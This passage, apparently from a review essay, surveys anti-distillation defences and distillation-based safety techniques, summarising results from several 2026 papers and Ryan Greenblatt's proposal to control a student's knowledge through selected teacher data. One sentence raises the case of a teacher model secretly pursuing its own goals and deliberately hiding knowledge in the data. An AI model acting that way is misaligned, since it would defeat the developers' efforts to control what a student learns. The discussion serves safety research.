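Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) show in *Distillation Traps and Guards* that blocking distillation in one subject can also damage the student in others. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher to keep solving maths problems while moving its probabilities away from those of a small model. On commonsense questions, which the fine-tuning did not cover, the teacher scored 78.0%, compared with 78.6% before. A 4-billion-parameter student distilled from it scored 8.8%, compared with 68.9% before distillation. A company protecting its model would welcome damage that spreads to other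 subjects, but in sanitization such damage would ruin the student.

Changing the teacher's text has the same difficulty. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences with one pair of Qwen models. Rewording the answers had little effect on the student, because it still learns the same thing from text that keeps its meaning. Removing the worked reasoning cut the student's accuracy on maths from 67.8% to 31.4%, but the teacher's own accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The student's ability to write code did not decline.

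Sanitization is easier than defending against copiers in one respect, because the developer controls how the student trains. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, studied copiers who adapt to a defence. One defence, antidistillation sampling, makes the teacher less likely to write text that would help a student. On GSM8K, it cut a student's accuracy from 57% to 34%. When training gave more weight to the most useful of the same passages, accuracy was 52%. Allouah and colleagues note that nobody had tested Fang and colleagues' matrix against such a student. A sanitizing developer has no reason to undermine the defence by reweighting the passages, and a later attacker normally has only the finished student.

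Their framework also suggests a way to target one topic. They define the value $v(x,y)$ of a passage $y$ written in response to a prompt $x$ as roughly how much training on it would reduce the student's loss on a chosen task. The teacher's best defence is then

$$\tilde p(y\mid x) \propto p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Allouah and colleagues used maths as the task, but a developer could use the loss on the deleted hazardous documents instead. The formula would then suppress whatever teaches that material.

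However, the formula would also suppress much harmless biology, because that would reduce the same loss. It would have little effect on passages that each reduce the loss only slightly, though small effects can add up, as they did in the digit experiments on subliminal learning.

In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) change the teacher's probabilities only at positions where a stand-in student is most sensitive to imitation. This is more selective than transforming every label and largely preserves the teacher's performance. But the method chooses positions by how much they help a student imitate the teacher, regardless of whether they convey dangerous knowledge.

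### Controlling knowledge through the distillation data

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued for choosing what the teacher demonstrates in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. He reasoned that some undesirable training data may be necessary to make a model capable. Once that model exists, it can generate examples on subjects the developer chooses, and a weaker or untrained student can learn from them.

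In the extreme case, the student could have very little explicit knowledge of AI, even if filtering text about AI out of the original model's training data would have made that model much less capable. Greenblatt cites Lee and colleagues' work as an example of this kind of control and says they arrived at the idea independently. He considers safety techniques based on distillation mildly to moderately promising overall.

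The proposal avoids some problems with soft labels, since the student can learn from selected text without seeing the teacher's full probabilities. But Greenblatt doubts that the developer can predict everything a student will infer. The student might learn what the stronger model was thinking about when it wrote a passage, even if the passage never mentions that topic. If the developer filtered out information about AI, the student might still learn about AI systems from the way the stronger model approaches its tasks. This concern applies the argument's premises to text, namely that hazardous knowledge shifts harmless outputs and that a student can learn from the shift.

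He raises three further difficulties. A student with good general abilities can work out some things it was never taught. A teacher secretly pursuing its own goals might deliberately hide knowledge in the data. And because developers can't easily predict what knowledge a student will need, they will be tempted to include more than they should.

One advantage of distillation is that it may take little enough compute to repeat. Greenblatt suggests leaving out part of the data, distilling again and checking whether a particular behaviour changes. A developer could use the same test to find which harmless-looking passages carry hazardous knowledge. He is confident that distillation would take little compute for abilities learned through reinforcement learning, but less sure about pretraining. For instance, he doesn't know whether distilling from GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model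 with a fifth of the original compute.

Greenblatt excludes methods that train a student to match another model's internals or build it from another model's pruned weights, because they would lose many of the safety advantages of distillation. The exclusion covers feature distillation and students that inherit their teacher's weights, such as the smaller Ministral 3 models.
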